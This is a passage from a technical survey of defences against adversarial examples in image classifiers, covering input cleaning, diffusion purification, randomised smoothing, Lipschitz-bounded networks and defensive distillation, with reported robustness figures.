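Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, cleaned images by cropping them. Their foveation, named after the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, cuts out a region of the image and enlarges it to the network's input size. If the network is roughly linear near the image, its score after a crop T is

wᵀT(x) + wᵀT(r)

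Training on ImageNet teaches a network to recognise objects at many positions and sizes, so cropping should barely change the first term. The network has not learned to respond the same way to a perturbation after it is shifted, so the second term shrinks when the crop moves the perturbation out of line with w.

On AlexNet, L-BFGS perturbations cut top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring) from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping to a box hand-drawn around the object restored it to 78.0%, and crops chosen by a model of visual attention restored it to 70.8%. These were the smallest perturbations the attack could find, so weakening them slightly was often enough to undo their effect. With perturbations of a fixed size, at the edge of visibility, foveation raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

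Luo and colleagues acknowledged that a network that uses foveation also has adversarial examples. Perturbations computed for the cropped object cut top-5 accuracy to between 1.8% and 3.1% on their three networks. They proposed switching to another crop, and a random shift brought accuracy back to between 77% and 83%. But this defence assumes that the attacker prepares for only one crop. An attacker could optimise over many random crops at once, much as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle optimised over viewpoints.

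### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used cleaning to detect adversarial examples. They ran the classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it. For each copy, they added up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original, which gave a score from 0 to 2. The system rejected the image if any copy's score exceeded a threshold, which they set to reject about 5% of ordinary images.

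One simplification rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels. With a single bit, every pixel becomes black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding usually removes a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on examples from Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack, but did nothing against their L0 attack, which changes a few pixels drastically. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, helped against the L0 attack.

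The combined detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It did much worse against some older attacks, catching only 21% of the fast gradient sign examples on CIFAR-10. All of these attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

Two months later, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the filters and the classifier together, treating the median filter as one more layer of the network. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so they ran the attack without rounding from several random starts and kept any image that still fooled the classifier once rounded. Every attack in the table succeeded on all the MNIST digits.

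| Defence | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|
| None | 1.38 |
| Median filter, 5 by 5 | 0.612 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 1.29 |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 1.57 |
| Rounding to 1 bit | 3.86 |
| Detector with rounding and 2 by 2 filter | 4.76 |

The largest filter more than halved the distortion needed for a successful attack, so cleaning can make a classifier easier to attack even when the filter is untrained. A 5 by 5 median filter probably erases much of a thin pen stroke and leaves the digit closer to another class. The full detector, however, made the attack harder. It raised the distortion needed from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST, where such a change is visible, and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10, where He and colleagues considered even larger changes imperceptible.

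In the final version of their paper, Xu and colleagues replied that the attack succeeded on only 68% of digits against their own classifier with a much stricter threshold, and on 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. But that attack keeps the L2 size of the change small while letting single pixels change a lot (the largest change averaged 0.79), so it is a poor test of what an attacker could do within an L-infinity limit.

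An attacker can get past the detector without knowing about it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead, in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. At κ = 10, the value that Xu and colleagues had used, none of the untargeted MNIST examples got past the detector. At κ = 40, 87% did. On CIFAR-10 the rate rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50. Squeezing returns an example that has barely crossed the boundary to its old label, so the predictions disagree and the detector catches it, whereas an example deep inside the wrong region keeps its wrong label and the predictions agree. This takes more distortion than an attack aimed at the detector, about 1.4 on CIFAR-10 compared with the 0.601 that He and colleagues needed.

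Simple filters have the same weakness in newer systems. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on 60 pages of a web shop read by AI agents. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

### Diffusion models as cleaners

Other researchers replaced filters with generative models, which learn what real images look like. The early ones did badly against attacks designed with them in mind. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several defences and reported that PixelDefend, a cleaner from 2018, had a robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) of only 9% on CIFAR-10. The paper proposed a stronger cleaner, DiffPure, based on a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into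 images by removing a little noise at a time.

DiffPure first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise z,

√α x + √(1 − α) z

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. The noise should drown the perturbation, and the model should restore what the noise destroyed. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed images never move further apart as the noise increases. Too much noise also drowns the object, so the best amount is somewhere in between.

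On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra training data. DiffPure also worked with an existing classifier and against kinds of attack it had not been trained on.

Measuring DiffPure's robustness is hard because backpropagation has to store the activations of dozens of cleaning steps, which takes more memory than is usually available. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that these gradients were too inaccurate for a strong attack. They backpropagated directly through a version with fewer denoising steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws of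 the noise. Under projected gradient descent, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with Lee and Kim's method.

Their results for other cleaners were worse. Many earlier tests had used a simple approximation of the cleaner in the backward pass, often treating the cleaner's output as equal to its input.

| Cleaner | Robust accuracy, approximate gradients | Robust accuracy, direct gradients |
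|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the shortcut failed against a diffusion model. Blur and JPEG compression barely change an image, so treating them as if they did nothing gives a usable gradient, but a diffusion model substantially changes even clean images.

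*ADBM* (2024) computed the gradient through the whole process and obtained 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's figure. DiffPure therefore gives some protection, but far less than its first evaluation indicated, and less than adversarial training does.

### What the diffusion model does to a perturbation

Purifying an adversarial image with a diffusion model moves it further from the clean original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that the L2 distance between adversarial CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. A measure of structural similarity also got worse.

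Most of this movement comes from the random noise. Yuezhang and Wei got widely scattered results when they purified the same image repeatedly, but tightly clustered ones when they kept the noise fixed and varied the image slightly. In the second case, a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 shrank to 0.24. They attribute the genuine part of the robustness to this compression, which is the opposite of what Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder seems to have done. The compression is still not enough, since He et al. needed an average distortion of only 0.214 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

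The rest of the measured robustness comes from randomness. An attacker computes a perturbation for some draws of the noise, but the defender then uses a different one, so the attack direction is slightly wrong. Yuezhang and Wei cite an evaluation in which the attacker knew the draw, and robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. A real attacker couldn't normally know it, so 16.8% is too pessimistic a forecast for a deployed system. But the evaluation shows that much of the remaining 46% depends on the defender drawing noise that the attack wasn't computed for, which an attacker could overcome with repeated attempts.

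DiffPure is still the standard diffusion defence for images, according to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), even though several attacks have broken it. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of it against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes instead of fine noise, and measured 0.0% robust accuracy. DiffBreak's changes are not bounded by an Lp limit, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. Two newer purifiers, one of them TARO's own, were much more robust in the same test.

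### From averaging under noise to a guarantee

Averaging predictions under noise, the weakest of Gu and Rigazio's three methods, became the basis of a defence with a mathematical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published its best-known form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

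R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33.

The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies before and after a perturbation of length d, which shifts the whole cloud by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and most copies keep their labels whatever the classifier does. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and for that one the share of votes falls from p to

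Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half while d is less than R. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32, about the same as the average distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. If p is 0.99, R rises to 0.58.

Nobody can classify every noisy copy, so the defender estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong. A larger sample allows a larger R but takes more computation, since the classifier must run once for each copy.

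The formula assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also holds if the classifier includes a denoiser. An ordinary network makes many mistakes on noisy images, which lowers p, and a denoiser in front of it can raise p. Yuezhang and Wei report that other researchers have used diffusion models for this with some success. The denoiser may have blind spots, as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder did, but the mistakes they cause are counted in p. DiffPure does not have this guarantee, because it classifies one purified image instead of counting votes over many.

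The guarantee is for L2 distance, and it is weak for the L-infinity limits that most tests use. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74. To guarantee the label at that distance with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 0.75, or three quarters of the range from black to full brightness, and the classifier would have to give the same label to 99% of copies of the image with that much noise added.

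## Limiting how strongly the output responds to the input

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder undid existing adversarial examples, but fooling the autoencoder and classifier together took less distortion than fooling the classifier alone. They next changed how the classifier learns, so that a small change to the pixels would change its output only slightly. An image that the network classifies by a clear margin would then keep its label under any small perturbation, including those not yet computed.

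### Flat at one point or limited everywhere

Researchers have tried to keep two different quantities small. One is the Jacobian at the training images, whose entries give the rate at which each output changes with each pixel at exactly that point. The other is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′.

A function's derivative at one input can be zero even when its Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere, is large. For example, a ReLU unit that computes max(0, 100(x − 0.05)) for a single input x is off at x = 0, so its derivative there is zero. But its output reaches 1 at x = 0.06, and its Lipschitz constant is 100.

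A small Jacobian at an image does not guarantee that the output will respond weakly to changes at nearby inputs. A small Lipschitz constant does guarantee this, but it is harder to achieve because it restricts the network on every possible input, including the majority that look nothing like photographs.

### From double backpropagation to the Deep Contractive Network

If the loss is roughly linear near an image, a perturbation of L2 length ε can change the loss by at most about ε‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A network with a small input gradient is therefore hard to fool as long as the linear approximation holds.

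The obvious way to keep the gradient g small is to add a penalty λ‖g‖₂² to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Computing g already takes a backward pass, so differentiating the penalty with respect to the weights requires a second pass back through the first. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun called this method double backpropagation in 1992. They wanted to improve generalisation, as *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) notes, not to defend against attacks.

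Gu and Rigazio started from a related method, the contractive autoencoder, which Salah Rifai and colleagues introduced in 2011. If h is the autoencoder's hidden representation of an image x, the contractive version minimises

reconstruction loss + λ‖∂h/∂x‖

where ∂h/∂x is the Jacobian of the representation and the bars stand for its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two terms pull against each other. The penalty alone would make h the same for every image, but the autoencoder still has to tell the training images apart to reconstruct them. It can therefore only afford to ignore directions in which those images hardly vary.

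The Deep Contractive Network applies the same idea to a classifier. If y is the network's output, Gu and Rigazio would ideally have minimised

classification loss + λ‖∂y/∂x‖

By the chain rule, ∂y/∂x is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers, Jₖ…J₂J₁. They considered its derivatives too expensive to compute in ordinary backpropagation, so they penalised each layer separately:

classification loss + λ₁‖J₁‖ + λ₂‖J₂‖ + … + λₖ‖Jₖ‖

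The penalty takes little computation because each term involves only one layer. For a ReLU layer, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the units that the current image activates, so the penalty is close to ordinary weight decay applied only to those units.

The norm of the network's Jacobian is at most the product of the norms of its layers' Jacobians, so shrinking each layer's norm limits the whole network's. But a layer-by-layer penalty can also discourage harmless behaviour. If one layer stretches a direction tenfold and the next maps it to zero, the output doesn't respond to that direction, yet the penalty still counts the stretching. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their version might not find the best solution to the original problem and that it limits what the network can learn.

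### A modest gain in distortion

They trained their four MNIST classifiers again with the penalty and attacked them in the same way as before.

| Classifier | Clean error, original | Clean error, with penalty | Distortion, original | Distortion, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, then softmax | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
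| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The attack still succeeded on every digit. The average distortion it needed rose by 27% for the smallest network and by only 8% for the one built on an autoencoder. Three of the four networks also made about a quarter to a third more mistakes on clean digits.

These percentages treat the distortions as root mean squares. Gu and Rigazio's printed formula has no square root. If it were right, the best result would be a 13% rise in the root mean square, and the perturbations would be about 0.33 per pixel instead of the 0.107 shown in the table.

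Training with random noise did almost as well. In the limit of very weak noise, adding Gaussian noise to the training images is equivalent to the ideal penalty on ∂y/∂x, but training then requires many passes over the data. Gu and Rigazio tested this on the network with two layers of 200 units, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Training | Clean error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 0.087 |
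| Noise on the pixels | 1.8% | 0.095 |
| Noise on the pixels and hidden layers | 2.0% | 0.099 |
| Contractive penalty | 2.0% | 0.102 |
| Contractive penalty and noise on the pixels | 2.2% | 0.108 |

The Deep Contractive Network's penalty made the smallest successful perturbation larger, but it achieved little as a defence. Adding noise to every layer gave four fifths of that improvement with the same error on clean images.

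### Penalising the whole gradient

Later work returned to penalising the gradient of the whole network. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, proposed a family of penalties on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) describes their algorithm as heuristic and offers an efficient deterministic one, similar to backpropagation, that works for many kinds of gradient penalty. This made the layer-by-layer shortcut unnecessary. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez revived double backpropagation as a defence in 2017, penalising the squared input gradient of the cross-entropy.

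A network can have a small gradient at the data points without being robust, because its output may still change sharply nearby. Most attacks follow the gradient, so such a network can defeat a weak attack even though the same adversarial examples still exist. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) warn in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that measuring a network's sensitivity by the size of its input gradient gives a false sense of security.

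In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST in four ways: normally, with a penalty on the Jacobian, with a penalty on the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector), and with their own penalty on the range of possible outputs. To apply their own penalty, they calculated an interval for each logit that was certain to contain it under every allowed perturbation, and penalised the product of the intervals' widths. They tested the networks with a worst-case calculation instead of an attack, counting the test digits for which an adversarial example could not be ruled out when each pixel could change by up to 5% of its range.

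| Penalty | Clean error | Size of the Jacobian | Digits without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond weight decay | 0.92% | 17.47 | 96.55% |
| Spectral norms | 0.95% | 12.49 | 97.53% |
| Jacobian | 2.74% | 2.75 | 71.73% |
| Range of outputs | 2.26% | 7.75 | 12.62% |

The Jacobian penalty made the Jacobian about six times smaller but left most digits without a guarantee. The penalty on the range of outputs left the Jacobian nearly three times as large as the Jacobian penalty did, but it gave a guarantee for 87% of the digits because it controls the network's behaviour throughout the region around each image, not only at the image itself.

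The comparison favours Wang and colleagues' method because the worst-case calculation uses the same approximation that their penalty minimised during training. That approximation can be very loose on a network that wasn't trained for it. A digit without a guarantee may have no adversarial example, so the 96.55% for ordinary training is not an attack's success rate.

### Multiplying the bounds of the layers

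Szegedy and colleagues had already set out the global approach in 2013. Take a ReLU layer, max(0, Wx + b), and change its input by r. The bias b cancels out when one output is subtracted from the other, and setting negative values to zero can bring two numbers closer together but never push them further apart. The layer's output therefore moves by at most the length of Wr, and

‖Wr‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖r‖

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. A convolution is also a linear operation, so it has a spectral norm too. Szegedy and colleagues calculated it with a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency.

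The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the bounds multiply. If Lₖ is the bound for layer k, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most

L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ

For AlexNet, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the fully connected ones. Their product is 792,792. This excludes AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have their own bounds.

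It also assumes that max pooling can't enlarge a change, which is true only if the pooling windows don't overlap. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the bound on the enlargement is √n when a value belongs to n windows. AlexNet's windows overlap, and one activation can be the largest in four of them, so each of its three pooling layers can double a change. That would raise the product to more than six million.

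### What large and small bounds prove

The bound of 792,792 for AlexNet is calculated as if every layer received its input change in exactly the direction that it stretches most, so it does not show that AlexNet has adversarial examples. For example, the first of two layers without ReLUs might multiply one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second might do the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

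A small bound, by contrast, is a proof, provided that it is small compared with the differences between the logits. Dividing all the logits by 1,000 divides the Lipschitz constant by 1,000 and changes no label on any image, so it makes the network no more robust. What matters is the ratio of the two. Let M be the margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others. A perturbation r moves the vector of logits by at most L‖r‖₂. The worst case for the margin is a move that lowers the top logit and raises its rival by equal amounts, which changes the difference between them by √2 times the length of the move. So no perturbation with an L2 length below

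R = M / (√2 L)

can change the label. This is a Lipschitz certificate, and once L is known it takes a single forward pass to compute.

With L = 792,792 and a margin of 10, R is about 0.000009. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, that is less than 1/400 of one grey level in a single pixel, so the certificate is correct but covers changes too small to be useful.

The margin alone is just as uninformative. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around a CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary network, ResNet-56, and for one with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

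Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training loss, but they did not try it.

### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues built a network around this suggestion in 2017. They aimed to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of these constants could not grow with depth. For cross-entropy, the average loss under the worst perturbation of L2 length ε exceeds the ordinary loss by at most √2 Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant.

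Their method keeps the rows of each weight matrix at right angles to one another and of length 1, which makes all its singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) equal to 1. A matrix with this property is called a Parseval tight frame. Restoring it exactly after every training step would be too slow, so Cisse and colleagues made one small correction instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

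This correction changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which moves it towards 1. With β = 0.0003, the setting used for CIFAR, one correction reduces a singular value of 2 only to 1.998, so the constraint takes effect only over many steps.

A convolution uses each input value several times, so Cisse and colleagues scaled down its output to compensate. They also used residual networks, which add the output of a block of layers to the block's input. Adding two branches that each have a constant of 1 can give a constant of 2, so they replaced the sum with a weighted average.

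They tested the result on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method. The table's column headings give the size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, converted from decibels.

| Network | Clean | 0.3% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
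| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.08% | 92.51% | 86.89% | 84.53% |

Unlike the contractive penalty, the Parseval constraint slightly improved accuracy on clean images. It also sped up training. It helped most against small perturbations. Against the largest ones, it raised accuracy by two percentage points, while adversarial training raised it by almost 18.

The constraint gives no guarantee as it stands, because a tutorial-style certificate needs a strict limit. The singular values clustered tightly around 1 in the networks that Cisse and colleagues examined, but Brau and colleagues point out that a few correction steps only bring the matrices close to satisfying the constraint. Small excesses compound across layers, so the norms of 28 layers multiply to almost 4 if each is 1.05.

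A stronger attack also removed the advantage. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained several versions of a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and attacked them with 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's method. The table shows the accuracy at each L2 perturbation size.

| L2 size of the perturbation | Parseval | Weight decay | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
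|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.30% | 98.31% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| 0.2 | 71.35% | 72.38% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| 0.5 | 17.92% | 20.98% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| 1.0 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

The Parseval network did slightly worse than plain weight decay at every size. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because Parseval training does nothing to widen the margins and does not account for batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales activations and can undo the effect of the constraint on the weights.

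### Training for the certificate itself

Lipschitz-margin training, the last column of the table, builds the certificate into the loss. At every training step, it computes an upper estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant L, including the normalisation layers, and adds √2 cL to every logit except the correct one. The network then reaches a low loss only if the correct logit leads by more than √2 cL, which is the condition for a guaranteed radius of c. If the user chooses an extremely large c, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every image, which is stable but cannot classify.

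Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated a layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose. This turns the vector towards the direction the layer stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough, and it takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

On a small MNIST network with ordinary training, the product bound was about 40 times the steepest slope found. Lipschitz-margin training reduced this ratio to 1.42, so the bound is loose mainly because ordinary training does nothing to tighten it. The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is more than the 0.97 that DeepFool typically needed to fool the ordinary network.

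An L2 radius of 1.02 on an MNIST digit guarantees the label against L-infinity changes of up to 0.036. Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had used a method that needed much more computation to guarantee more than 94% of digits against changes of 0.1 on the same network. Lipschitz-margin training had the advantage of also working on larger networks, but its guarantees there were weak, with a median radius of 0.029 on SVHN. A modified version raised the median above 0.08 but lowered accuracy on clean images to 86%.

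### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer networks satisfy the constraint exactly. Most are built from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. If every layer preserves lengths, none of them shrinks a change in its input, so the product bound is nearly exact.

One way to get an orthogonal matrix is to compute it from an unrestricted one. For any square matrix θ, the matrix A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The transpose of exp(A) is then exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. Training can change θ freely, and the layer will always have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The drawback is that the network has to recompute the exponential throughout training.

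Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid most of that computation by updating the orthogonal matrix directly. Each training step multiplies it by the exponential of a very small A, for which the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, they replace the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. They also prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its block of weights has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions by shifting some channels by one pixel and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices.

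The usual score for these networks is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. *LiST* (2026) describes it as a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed more often. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading network from 2025, using figures Hu and colleagues report.

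| Dataset | L2 radius | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (clean accuracy) | 87.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0 (clean accuracy) | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 40.7% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt is much larger, with 512 million parameters versus 68 million on CIFAR-10 and two billion versus 86 million on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, both networks were trained on extra images from a diffusion model. Most of LipNeXt's gain is on clean images and at the smallest radius.

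The CIFAR-10 results mean that for over half the test images, no attack can succeed within an L2 radius of 108/255, or 0.42. That is more than the average of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on an undefended network. But the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, about four times as far. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 had a certified accuracy of 22.4% and classified only 41.0% of clean images correctly. The best earlier network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% and a clean accuracy of 18.8%.

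More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%. They also know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so their slope grows without limit as the input grows, and they have no Lipschitz constant.

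Errors in computing a certificate can also make it invalid. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the guaranteed radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues added an error term to correct for this. With a single random start, the correction is guaranteed only about a 20% chance of holding, but with 128 starts the chance of failure is below one in a trillion. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, another Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found far more adversarial examples within that distance than a valid certificate would permit.

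Randomised smoothing also limits how strongly the output responds to the input, because averaging over noise of standard deviation σ limits the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) to 1/σ for any classifier. Its guarantee requires sampling, whereas that of a Lipschitz-bounded network does not. Both methods guarantee that the label is stable, but not that it is correct.

### Units that respond only near a template

Goodfellow and colleagues considered a more radical change in 2014. If networks are vulnerable because their units are too linear, a designer could use units of another kind. A linear unit responds more and more strongly the further its input moves in one direction. A radial basis function unit compares the input with a stored template μ, and its response is highest at the template and fades in every direction:

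p = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

This is the simplest form, which uses one positive number β for all directions. A network of such units can classify with high confidence only images close to a template.

On MNIST, a radial basis function network with no hidden layers misclassified 55.4% of the fast gradient sign examples at ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. The radial basis function network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits and 1.2% on the adversarial digits it misclassified, while the maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. A system could withhold its prediction whenever confidence is as low as 1.2%.

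Goodfellow and colleagues called these networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples" in this limited sense, but their test doesn't fully support even that claim, because the fast gradient sign method is designed to lower the probability of the correct class, not to raise the probability of a wrong one. An attacker who wanted a confident mistake would move the image towards another class's template, and the experiment did not measure how far the image would have to move.

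Template matching also generalises badly, which is a larger problem. Moving a digit a few pixels to one side doesn't affect how a person reads it, but can make the image very different from its template. Deep networks handle such variation by building up features over many layers, so Goodfellow and colleagues tried deep radial basis function networks and several other designs with quadratic units. Every model with enough inhibition from these units to resist adversarial perturbations had a high error rate on its training data.

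This is probably because both the response and its derivative are close to zero far from the template. When the exponent is −10, the response is about 0.00005, and the gradient that should move the template towards the image shrinks by the same factor. In a deep stack, most units start far from anything useful, so they receive almost no gradient to correct them. ReLU units avoid this problem because they pass gradients back unchanged whenever they are active. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that better optimisation methods would one day make it possible to train less linear models.

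## Defences that hid the gradient, and how a defence is tested

Vanishing gradients, which kept deep radial basis function networks from learning, can also stop an attack. Several early defences made the gradient with respect to the pixels zero or useless, so the attacks of the time failed even though the networks still had adversarial examples close to the original images. Researchers call this gradient masking.

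A classifier with a single input x can show how masking differs from robustness. Suppose it labels x "yes" whenever x is above 0.5. If its score is x − 0.5, the slope is 1 everywhere, and an attacker at x = 0.48 can tell that increasing x will help. If its score is 1 above the threshold and −1 below it, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the attacker learns nothing from it. Every input gets the same label from both versions, so they are equally robust, and raising x from 0.48 by just over 0.02 changes the label in both. Robustness depends only on the labels that a network gives to the images within ε of the original, while the gradient also depends on how the network computes its scores.

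### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress large networks by training a small network on the probabilities that a large one assigns to each image, instead of on the labels. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size because they wanted robustness rather than compression.

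The method uses a softmax with an extra number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

With T = 1, this is the ordinary softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 then give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 20, the same logits give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
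2. Run the training images through this network at the same temperature and record its probabilities, the "soft labels".
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the new network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to help because ordinary labels train a network to be fully confident even when an image is ambiguous. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the first network might give the two digits probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the new network can learn from this that they are similar. But they also pointed out that ideal training would make the new network an exact copy of the first. If so, any gain in robustness has to come from imperfect training.

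Their other argument was about the Jacobian. At temperature T, the derivative of the probability of class i with respect to pixel xⱼ is

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ/T) Σ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ), summed over all classes l

They concluded from the division by T that a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian as long as the logits stay the same. A small change to the pixels would then barely affect the output.

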